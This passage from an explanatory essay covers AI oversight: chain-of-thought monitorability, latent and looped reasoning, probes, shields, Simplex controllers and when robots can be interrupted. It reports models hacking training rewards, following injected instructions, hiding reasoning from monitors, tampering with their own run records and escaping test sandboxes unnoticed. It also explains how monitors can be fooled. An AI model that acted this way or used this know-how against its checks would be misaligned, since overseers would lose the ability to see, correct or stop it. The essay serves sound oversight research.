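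The bearing-fault analyser shows why a system's layout doesn't determine whether an interface keeps its meaning when the parts are trained together. Suppose engineers retrained the network in the chain version only on whether the final recommendation, "run" or "replace", was correct. The rules recommend replacement for every kind of damage, so the network could mix up the inner and outer rings without causing a wrong recommendation. If it did, the log would contain the wrong part, even though the diagram would still show one message passing in one direction.

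In the loop version, if engineers train the network separately on bearings with known faults and keep the rules fixed, "inner ring" has the same intended meaning in every round. The network can still make mistakes, and its scores may contain more information than their names suggest, as in the experiment with odd and even digits. But a fixed rule that only checks whether a score is above a threshold can't learn to use that extra information.

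## What is left to oversee when the loop runs inside the model?

A single language model can now do the work of the bearing analyser's whole loop. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In that text it can propose an answer, check it and revise it. Suppose an engineer gives one a vibration reading with a peak at 144 Hz, along with the bearing's dimensions and speed. The model might write:

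1. "The outer ring is the most likely fault."
2. "Outer-ring damage in this bearing would peak at 96 Hz, but the peak is at 144 Hz."
3. "Inner-ring damage would peak at 144 Hz, so the fault is in the inner ring."

In the modular version, the network makes the guess, the rules check it, and an engineer can read the messages between them. Here one network writes all three lines, so the check isn't independent of the guess, and there is no boundary where engineers could put a symbolic interface. The text still works partly as an interface, because the model reads its earlier lines as it writes the next one. How useful the text is to an overseer depends on how much of the work has to pass through it, and newer models can do far more of the work without writing it out.

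### Why long reasoning passes through the text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer uses results from the layer below, at the current token and at earlier ones, so information inside the network only moves up the stack. At the top, the model picks the next token, which goes back in at the bottom. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that feeding tokens back in is the only way for information to get from later layers to earlier ones.

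The number of layers in a model limits how far it can reason without writing. Suppose each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before. In a model with *L* layers, such a chain can pass through at most *L* layers before the model has to write something down. If the model writes *T* tokens along the way, the chain can pass through about *T* × *L* layers. For a model with 60 layers, the limit is 60 layers without writing and about 30,000 if it writes 500 tokens.

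However, the text is an incomplete record. While writing line 3, the model can also use activations from line 1 that never affected any word. These activations are a side path, and they can hold far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072, while the vector behind it might contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits.

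Korbak and colleagues, a group of 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, give two reasons why monitors can still learn a lot from the text. A model needs to write its reasoning down on hard enough tasks, and it often does so anyway on easier ones. The first reason is stronger, but it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, not that people can understand it. To argue that people can understand it, the group points out that models learn from human writing and so tend to use words with their ordinary meanings.

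When models have exploited flaws in their training rewards or obeyed instructions injected by a website, their reasoning has often shown it explicitly, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". This may be partly because developers usually reward only the final result, which puts less pressure on the reasoning than on the answer to look acceptable.

Korbak and colleagues caution that some harmful actions need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. A model could also write only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations. If a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

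They also expected training to create a risk, because reasoning that developers reward for looking good may stop showing how the model reaches its decisions. This happened to the model that Anwar and colleagues trained against a monitor. OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought during training and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

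### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. One way to test this is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. An engineer could edit line 2 to give 144 Hz as the peak for outer-ring damage, delete line 3, and let the model continue. If the model still answers "inner ring", the edited line probably didn't determine its answer.

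Monitorability is a different property, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The bearing model might have recognised inner-ring damage immediately and written the three lines without relying on them. Those lines would be unfaithful, but an engineer could still check both frequencies against the manufacturer's data and catch a wrong diagnosis.

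In December 2025, OpenAI measured monitorability by testing whether a second model could detect particular behaviours. The score was the share of bad cases the monitor caught multiplied by the share of good cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. According to *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

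Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) had little effect on this at the scale OpenAI studied. A developer could therefore get reasoning that is easier to monitor, at a similar level of ability, by running a smaller model for longer. But if longer reasoning helps a monitor, a newer model that solves the same problem in fewer words gives the monitor less evidence to check.

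### Latent reasoning and looped transformers

Researchers have also developed designs that need less text, or none. In an ordinary transformer, the vector at the top of the stack, *h*(t), determines the next token, and the software converts that token back into a vector for the next pass. In latent reasoning, the model skips the token:

ordinary: *h*(t) → token → input(t+1)

latent: *h*(t) → input(t+1)

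The model can repeat this many times before it writes anything, which avoids the 17-bit limit but leaves people no text to read for those steps. Latent reasoning may not even have labels like those in MuZero's search, where an engineer could read the name of the move that led from one latent state to the next.

A looped transformer still writes tokens, but it runs some of its layers several times before choosing each token. If *B* is the repeated block of layers and *h* is the vector going into it, two passes compute *B*(*B*(*h*)). This makes the computation deeper without adding weights. The idea dates to the Universal Transformer of 2018, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese edition of an article by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. More recent examples include ByteDance's Ouro and the openly available Nanbeige4.2-3B.

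This table compares the designs for a hypothetical model with 60 layers. The looped version runs the middle 40 layers twice, so each token takes 10 + 80 + 10 = 100 layers of computation.

| Design | Longest chain without text | Longest chain over 500 steps | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 layers | About 30,000 | Work done between one token and the next |
| Looped | 100 layers | About 50,000 | More work between one token and the next |
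| Latent | About 30,000 layers | About 30,000 | All the reasoning before the answer |

A looped version of the bearing model might reject the outer ring during its second pass and write only line 3. The log would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the model had considered another fault. With latent reasoning, the log would contain only the diagnosis.

Looping can reduce how much the model needs to write, though it doesn't remove any particular text. Latent reasoning does remove text, but a designer could make the model return to words at regular intervals. Korbak and colleagues suggest studying such mixtures to see how much visibility they preserve.

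### Did looping make GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor?

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. The site said the technique could hide some or all of a model's reasoning. OpenAI disputed the report, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). The company acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but said this was not intentional.

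OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards unmonitorable models. He said that the computations in today's leading models, including Astra, are less than twice as deep as GPT-4's, 华尔街见闻 reports. In the table above, the looped model would fit that description and the latent one would not, so his statement is consistent with modest looping but not with hundreds of unwritten steps.

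Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping explains the shorter reasoning. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so it needs less written reasoning to correct them. Raschka compares two earlier OpenAI models, noting that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is less interpretable.

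That is a reasonable explanation for shorter text, but the monitor has less to read whatever the cause. The cause matters more to developers, who could stop using looping if it were responsible. If better models simply need to write less, developers may have to train or run them differently to get the text back.

### Two warning signs in OpenAI's studies

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Wang, Low and colleagues (November 2026), examines the causes in more detail. It tracks two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor. The first is solving problems without a chain of thought. As a model gets better at this, fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning. The second is controllability, the model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains. A model with more control could leave out whatever a monitor needs.

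Lower perplexity went with better reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of documents. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a document the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model has a perplexity of 4 if it gives every correct token a probability of 25%, and 2 if it gives each a probability of 50%. Developers have good reason to lower perplexity, since doing so usually means a better model. Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase controllability.

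Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, and neither shows that a model will hide anything. But from the two together, the researchers conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

OpenAI had been more optimistic in March. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often stated in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

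Controllability scores have since risen. OpenAI's system card for Astra, published in September, reports scores of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. The March researchers had called the test an early warning, and said they didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

The March and November results also seem to conflict on reinforcement learning. In the March study, controllability fell more than tenfold as a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, went through reinforcement learning. In November, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could raise controllability. OLMo's reinforcement learning used only mathematics, so the effect may depend on what the training rewards, and perhaps on the model's size. Developers can't count on more training to keep controllability low.

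In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence from several sources for the same relationship between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and argues that looping can add to the effect. draganover calls on every leading developer to publish how the two are related in its own models, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship holds generally, the chain of thought will become less informative even if nobody adopts latent reasoning.

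### What the UK tests found

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
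|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics solved without written working, in estimated student time | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Below 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (an unidentified model called Derwent) |

The minutes in the first row estimate how long strong competition students would need, not how long the model took. In September the Institute had put Astra at about 30 minutes and warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

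Student time is also a poor measure of how many dependent steps a problem needs. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on approaches that fail, while a network trained on thousands of similar problems may start with one that works. Astra's result is therefore compatible with the limit on unwritten steps. But the limit helps an overseer only on tasks that need more unwritten steps than it allows, and there are evidently fewer of those than there used to be.

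The Institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, and the Institute gave no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

All such results are harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. These thoughts still appear in the text, so researchers can see that the model might behave differently outside the test.

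Developers report the same trend. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked drop in monitorability for Astra. In some cases, the reasoning text was still useful for oversight. According to 凤凰网, some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, and their reasoning remained transparent when they did. The outside evaluator METR found no evidence that the agents had succeeded in altering the reasoning.

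UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm. The Institute thinks they are still useful, particularly when unwanted behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

### Watching actions instead

If the reasoning becomes less informative, an overseer can still watch what the model does. To make a payment or delete a file, the model has to go through an interface to the outside world, however it decided to act. Monitoring actions therefore doesn't depend on the model's architecture, and it will be no more or less effective on a model with latent reasoning.

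The sandbox test in the table is the best recent evidence on how well it works. The Institute asked models to try to get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach and do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. The 45% figure covers only the remaining runs, so the model got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off.

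The rise from below 15% to 45% may partly reflect better hacking. An attempt counts as a success only if the model escapes and the monitor raises no alarm, so the figure would rise if models escaped more often, even if the monitor missed the same share of escapes. The Institute's most reassuring finding is that the monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions. Overseers can use this by designing systems so that anything dangerous takes many visible steps.

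Some misbehaviour involves no suspicious action. If the bearing model deliberately gave a vague diagnosis when it could have given a precise one, its action log would show an ordinary report. To detect that, an overseer needs the model's reasoning, its activations or an independent estimate of how well it can do the job.

### Probes on activations

Activations exist whether or not the model writes anything, so probes are the most obvious substitute for reading the text. A typical probe takes the activations *h* at one layer and computes

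*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

where *p* is the estimated probability that some property is present. To train one that detects cheating on software tests, researchers might collect activations from a thousand runs that cheated and a thousand that didn't, then choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* that separate them best. The calculation is small enough to run on every token.

When cheating is rare, even a good probe can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 runs in a million involve cheating, and a probe catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest runs. It then flags 95 runs that cheated and 9,999 that didn't, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The probe could still help choose which runs a slower and more expensive monitor should examine, but a developer couldn't let it shut down an agent without further checks.

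Researchers who probed chess and Sokoban networks knew which concepts to look for, but deception is a much vaguer concept to probe for in a language model.

Latent reasoning would also make probes harder to train. Researchers can currently label a run as cheating because the model wrote that it would cheat. Without that text, they would have to label runs by their results, and the most worrying runs are those whose results look fine. A smaller difficulty is that a looped model runs the same layer several times for each token, so a probe that works on the first pass might not work on the second.

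Taylor and colleagues found that interpretability methods more ambitious than probes are still immature. Korbak and colleagues had written in 2025 that reliable interpretability tools for overseeing agents would take further research breakthroughs. The Institute's *Technical primer* says more broadly that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Part of the difficulty is that existing tests don't show what the newer tools add. *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails* (2026) observes that current language models already score about as high as possible on monitoring benchmarks just by reading the reasoning. It proposes five harder tasks, such as predicting when a model will stop reasoning, to encourage tools that use more than the text.

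Outside experts are starting to examine the internals of commercial models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. Goodfire's work could show whether interpretability methods help with a leading model, whose internals outsiders normally can't examine.

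### Training the text to be more informative

Developers might also be able to make the chain of thought more useful again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for containing information about the model's output. The reward needs no labels, and because it doesn't involve a monitor, the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

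They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the extra training made it easier for both text monitors and probes to predict unsafe responses. The reasoning also became more relevant to the final answer, which matters for an overseer who wants to edit the reasoning.

This result is promising, but a monitor can still misread informative text, as Anwar and colleagues showed earlier, and the reward doesn't stop a model from doing part of its reasoning in activations. It would be useful to know whether the method still works on a model like Astra, which can solve hard problems without writing anything down.

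### Will latent reasoning spread?

The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagreed about this, and the question is still open after the argument over Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took opposite sides. Both had co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak, in which they asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results.

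The main reason to expect more models to run the loop internally is efficiency. A vector can hold thousands of times as much information as a token, and a model that doesn't have to turn each intermediate result into words may need fewer steps. Companies are already experimenting with part of the idea in open looped models. Competition could push other developers to follow, even those who would prefer readable reasoning.

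However, developers have a practical reason to keep the written chain of thought, since they use it both to monitor a model and to find out why it failed. Pachocki's figure for depth suggests that leading models haven't moved far from the ordinary design. But Mills reports that Pachocki also expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor. So the chain of thought may become less useful even if latent reasoning doesn't take over.

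Part of this disagreement is about facts that only the developers know. Redwood Research has proposed that companies work with outside evaluators to report the opaque serial depth of their models, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text. For the hypothetical models above, that would be 60, 100 and about 30,000 layers. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public one from six months earlier, including prototypes used only for internal research. Redwood suggests that evaluators might not need to see the designs themselves if they can interview employees, and if employees have a way to tell them when a company's account is false.

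## Where can an overseer step in, and how fast must it be?

A warning is useful only if a person or software can act on it before the harm happens, and it also matters where in the system they act. In *Interruptibility as a Constraint on Hybrid Systems*, Cooper and Franks (1993) studied interruption in systems that combine symbolic components with neural networks. As psychologists, they were interested in what a plausible model of the mind needs, and argued that it must cope with unpredictable events, such as a threat from a predator. They defined an interruption as any disturbance to the normal functioning of a process, which includes accidental damage as well as a deliberate stop.

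### Interrupting a component or a channel

Cooper and Franks describe a symbolic component by its state *s* and the input *i* it receives at each step t. One function, *T*, gives its next state, and another, *O*, gives its output:

*s*(t+1) = *T*(*i*(t), *s*(t))  and  *o*(t) = *O*(*s*(t))

A state transition interruption occurs when the component moves to a different state from the one *T* gives. A channel interruption occurs when something delays, blocks or alters *o*(t) on its way to the next component.

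An overseer of the looped bearing analyser could interrupt a state transition by resetting the rule module so that it drops its current hypothesis, or interrupt a channel by holding back the module's request for a new frequency band. Interrupting a channel is usually easier because the overseer doesn't need to know which internal states are valid, but it is possible only where engineers have exposed an interface.

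A system's design can also determine when an interruption takes effect. Soar takes in new events only at its next decision, and Cooper and Franks point out that it could decide to ignore them. A stop message sent to Soar as ordinary input may therefore have no effect unless a rule gives it priority. Blocking commands before they reach the motors is more reliable.

In a standard neural network, a stop signal is one of many inputs and has no special status. Cooper and Franks suggest adding a dedicated connection that prevents a unit from firing, regardless of its other inputs.

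They also distinguish three ways in which interruptions in one component can relate to those in another:

- **Strong coupling:** every interruption of a given type in one component has a counterpart of one particular type in the other. For example, blocking the network's message always makes the rules halt.
- **Loose coupling:** there is always a counterpart, but its type can vary. The rules might halt, or they might send a garbled report.
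- **Open coupling:** an interruption in one component may have no counterpart in the other. The rules might carry on with old scores.

These terms describe how interruptions spread, whereas Medsker's loose and tight coupling describe how components exchange data. A system can be strongly coupled for one type of interruption and openly coupled for another, so an overseer who stops one component can't assume the rest will stop.

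When engineers join separate networks and rule systems, Cooper and Franks expect disturbances passing from network to rules to have different effects from those passing from rules to network. Suppose the bearing analyser recommends replacement when the damage score is at least 0.50. A little sensor noise lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.49, and the recommendation changes from "replace" to "run". If the rule module instead requests a slightly wrong frequency band, the network's score might drop from 0.80 to 0.77, leaving the diagnosis unchanged.

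This argument is based on how rules and networks generally behave, not on an experiment, and it has exceptions. The rules would also have ignored a drop from 0.80 to 0.77, and some networks change their answer after a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image. Still, it suggests that overseers should intervene through the rules where they can, because a corrected symbol usually takes full effect, while a small correction to a network's inputs may barely change its output.

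### Shields that plan ahead

A shield, the layer of rules that checks a system's actions, is a channel interruption that engineers prepare in advance. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute one for a system that learns by trial and error. Engineers supply a safety specification and a rough model of the environment. Software then treats the problem as a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows. It works out *W*, the set of situations from which the system can always stay safe. In a situation *g*, the shield permits these actions:

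allowed(*g*) = {*a* : *a* leads to a situation in *W*, whatever the environment does}

One example is a controller that learns to save energy by opening and closing the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot water tank. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in position for three seconds after each change to limit wear.

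If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres and nobody uses any water, the tank could gain 6 litres in three seconds and reach its limit. From 93 litres it could reach only 99, so the shield prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since closing it at 3 could empty the tank. If a monitor stepped in only when the tank was nearly full, the valve might not yet be allowed to close.

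Engineers can put the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works with a learner that has finished training and has no information about the shield. Its log is more useful too, because it shows every unsafe action the learner chose. When the learner picks from a safe list, the log can't show what it would have chosen without the list.

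The guarantee holds even if nobody understands the network, provided three conditions are met. The model must allow for everything the environment can do. If someone fits a pump that delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. The level sensor must be accurate enough for the shield to identify the current situation. The specification must cover the dangers people care about, and this one omits scalding water.

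The shield also has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that the learner may still choose unsafe actions, even if it was penalised for every correction during training.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates much of this work for simple grid worlds. Its software generates the model of the environment and computes the shield once, before training starts. In one world, the ground near lava is slippery, so users set the maximum risk the shield allows. In another, the software computes the shield for the worst an opponent could do. Generating the model is easy here because the world is a computer program. For a kitchen or a road, someone still has to build and check the model.

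### Switching to a simpler controller

A shield changes individual actions but leaves the learner in control, whereas the Simplex design replaces the whole controller when necessary. A capable learned controller normally runs the system while a monitor watches it. If the monitor detects danger, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. In a car, the simpler controller might only be able to brake while staying in the lane.

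The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a car travels at speed *v*, brakes at a rate *a*, and needs a time τ to detect a problem and switch controllers. It must keep at least this distance from an obstacle:

*d* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 20 metres per second with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the second term is 40 metres. If τ is 0.1 seconds, the car needs 42 metres to stop, and if τ is a full second, it needs 60. A slow monitor can therefore still support a guarantee, but it has to step in earlier, which restricts the learned controller more.

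The guarantee holds only if the simple controller can recover from every state in which it might take over. On ice, braking might drop to 1 metre per second squared. The second term would then be 200 metres, and switching at 42 metres would be much too late.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for machines such as drones and self-driving cars, with Simplex as the last layer of defence. Engineers would run tests to decide how much uncertainty should trigger the switch to a backup controller. The researchers stress that a threshold set this way is evidence about safety, not a formal guarantee. The contracts between components can include limits on response time, so an analysis can account for the monitor's delay.

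The monitor also needs accurate information. If it relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians and the network misses one, the monitor may not switch. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues want such components to report "unknown" when they are uncertain, which the monitor could treat as a reason for caution. That helps when the network's confidence is low, but not when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

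Researchers have formally verified an emergency braking system with a neural controller, using a model of the car. Verifying a large general-purpose model in this way is much harder. The proposed design doesn't let such models control a machine directly, but robot makers already do.

### A vector or a sentence

Two robot designs from 2025 divide the work between a slow network and a fast one, but connect them differently. According to Figure's *Helix*, the slow network in the company's humanoid robot has 7 billion weights. It reads the user's command and the camera images, and updates a latent vector seven to nine times a second. The fast network, with 80 million weights, uses the latest vector to issue 200 commands a second to the arms, hands, torso and head.

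*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a planner that sends instructions in ordinary language to an action model. If a user asks the robot to pack for a trip to London, the planner checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then tells the action model to "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model splits this instruction into segments that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It can also write out simple motions, such as closing the gripper, before making them.

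| | Helix | Gemini Robotics 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Message from slow to fast | One latent vector | An instruction in words |
| How often it changes | 7 to 9 times a second | When the planner moves on to the next step |
| Connection | Joint training through the vector | The planner calls the action model as a tool |
| Side path | The fast network also receives camera images | The action model also receives camera images |
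| How to edit the message | Change numbers whose effects are hard to predict | Rewrite the instruction |

An overseer can replace "rain jacket" with "umbrella" and predict fairly well what the robot will do. Helix passes a vector between its two networks, so an overseer can't make a similarly predictable edit there. A person can still change the overall request, because Helix accepts commands in words. When Figure asked it to "pick up the desert item", it correctly chose a toy cactus. But if it had chosen the wrong object, an overseer without tools for decoding the vector would have found out only when the hand moved. Engineers would also have to recheck any such tool after each round of joint training.

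The two designs differ less at the level of motor control. In both, a network produces motor commands that nobody can read as they happen. That network also receives visual input directly, so the message passed to it doesn't fully determine the movement. The Gemini team's evidence that written thoughts make the robot easier to interpret is qualitative, and doesn't establish that each thought controls the motion that follows.

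The successors have kept the same general approaches. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a version that still passes latent vectors to the fast network, which now controls the whole body. This version also adds a third network that issues 1,000 commands a second to keep the robot balanced. The third network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code that engineers could have inspected line by line.

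In September 2026, Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 homes that were new to the robots, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026). The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Pretraining on a large collection of human behaviour raised the success rate from 8% to 56%. With 44% of attempts still failing, these robots will often need to stop or recover partway through a task.

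*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind's planner, released in July 2026, can direct any action model a developer connects to it. That is a good reason to keep the planner's instructions in a form other systems can use, since a private code between two jointly trained networks wouldn't work with a different action model. The company released its newest action model in November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) lists safety among the improvements.

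Some researchers want to remove the separation. *Fast-in-Slow* puts the fast system inside the slow one, on the grounds that a separate fast model can't make full use of the slow model's knowledge. This might make the robot work better, but an overseer could lose the most convenient place to interrupt it.

### Two hundred actions late

If a robot takes *f* actions a second and a monitor needs τ seconds to respond, the response arrives *f*τ actions late. At 200 actions a second, a one-second response arrives 200 actions late, and a hand moving at half a metre per second has travelled 50 centimetres by then. The response times in this table are illustrative.

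| Overseer | Response time | Actions at 200 a second | Balance commands at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against a stored limit | 0.1 ms | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| Small classifier | 2 ms | Less than 1 | 2 |
| Person pressing a stop button | 250 ms | 50 | 250 |
| Language model reading a log | 1 s | 200 | 1,000 |

Making the robot wait for approval of each action, as a user can with an agent's tool calls, isn't practical here. If the monitor took one second to check each action, one second of movement would take more than three minutes.

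Engineers can avoid the problem by doing the slow work of setting limits in advance. They can set a maximum speed, a maximum force or a region the hand must not enter, and simple software can check every command against these limits. The slow monitor can still change them. If it detects that a child has entered the room, it can lower the maximum speed, and the fast check will enforce the new limit.

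Fast classifiers can catch problems that are hard to express as limits, such as a grip that looks likely to fail. But a classifier that checks 200 actions a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of them will raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. Engineers could require ten alarms in a row, which adds about 50 milliseconds of delay, but this filters out fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so the classifier will tend to repeat its mistakes.

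An overseer could also check Helix's latent vector about eight times a second, which would produce a false alarm roughly every two minutes at the same error rate. But it would miss anything the fast network gets directly from the cameras.

Pausing the slow component gives a monitor more time, but what the system does during the pause depends on its design. Helix's fast network always uses the most recent vector from the slow network, so if the slow network stops, the robot keeps pursuing its last goal. To stop the robot, an overseer has to block the fast network's commands or supply a vector that makes the robot hold still. Finding such a vector would take some testing.

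With Gemini Robotics 1.5, an overseer can hold back the next instruction while the robot finishes the current one. If each instruction takes three seconds to carry out and the check takes one, the monitor doesn't have to slow the robot down, as long as the planner prepares each instruction at least a second before the robot needs it. The July planner thinks ahead while the robot is acting, which avoids what Hansen and Xu call "stop-and-think" pauses. This could help a monitor if the next instruction is ready sooner, but it also removes pauses in which a person might have stepped in.

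That planner can do some of the monitoring itself. Hansen and Xu report that it halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed only when the area was clear. In a separate test, it had to find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. Helix would take 192 actions in that time. An error that large seems acceptable for noticing that someone has entered a room, but not for catching a slipping glass.

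### When stopping does harm

In one demonstration, Helix 02 lifts a dishwasher door with its foot because its hands are full. If someone cut the power at that moment, the robot would probably fall and drop the dishes. A safer stop would keep the balance network running while the robot put its foot down and then stood still. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its action model has moved from controlling a humanoid's upper body to controlling whole-body tasks, so the same problem now applies to its robots.

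The bearing analyser could cause similar trouble if it controlled a furnace's cooling fan. Stopping the fan at once would protect the bearing but might overheat the furnace. This is why Simplex hands over to another controller instead of switching the learned one off.

A safe stopping point is a moment when a system can halt without causing harm and someone can later resume or undo its work. If a warning isn't urgent, the overseer can let the system continue to the next such point, with a deadline after which it stops anyway. Suppose a robot needs two seconds to put down a hot pan, and each second carries a 1% chance of an accident. Waiting carries a risk of about 2%, so it is better than an abrupt stop with a 10% chance of an equally bad accident.

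Estimates of progress are a poor guide to where a robot can safely stop. Helix predicts what percentage of its task is complete, and the July planner sorts video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy. But a robot can usually stop safely halfway through folding a towel, while it may not be able to halfway through handing someone a knife. Developers need to label safe stopping points separately, or give the robot a tested way to reach one.

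The handovers in a pipeline are natural places to stop it. If someone halts the invoice payment chain after the routing model has finished, no money has moved, and an engineer can restart from a saved message as she would in a replay. Once the money has left the account, a restart can't bring it back, and someone has to request a refund, which may fail.

Stopping a loop is harder because several components may be partway through the same exchange. Suppose an engineer stops the looped bearing analyser just after the rule module has requested a new frequency band. If she later restores only the network from an earlier save, the rule module might process the network's old scores as if they were for the new band. She needs a snapshot of every component from the same round, including any undelivered messages.

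A loop that acts on the outside world also needs a record that survives the rollback. If an agent pays an invoice and an engineer then restores the agent's memory to a point before the payment, the agent may pay again. The payment service can refuse the duplicate if each payment has a unique number.

Helix doesn't have rounds, because its two networks run at different speeds. During training, Figure feeds them inputs from slightly different times to match the delay between them in normal use. After a long pause, the slow network's stored vector describes a much older scene than the fast network was trained to handle, and someone may have moved the cup the robot was reaching for. It is probably safest to restart the slow network first and let the robot move only after a new vector arrives.

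Whether the robot should restart by itself depends on why it stopped. Automatic restarting makes sense if a person was in the way and has left. If an overseer stopped the robot because it was following a bad plan, restoring the saved state would also restore that plan, so someone should correct the plan before letting the robot continue.

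## What do readable interfaces cost, and will they last?

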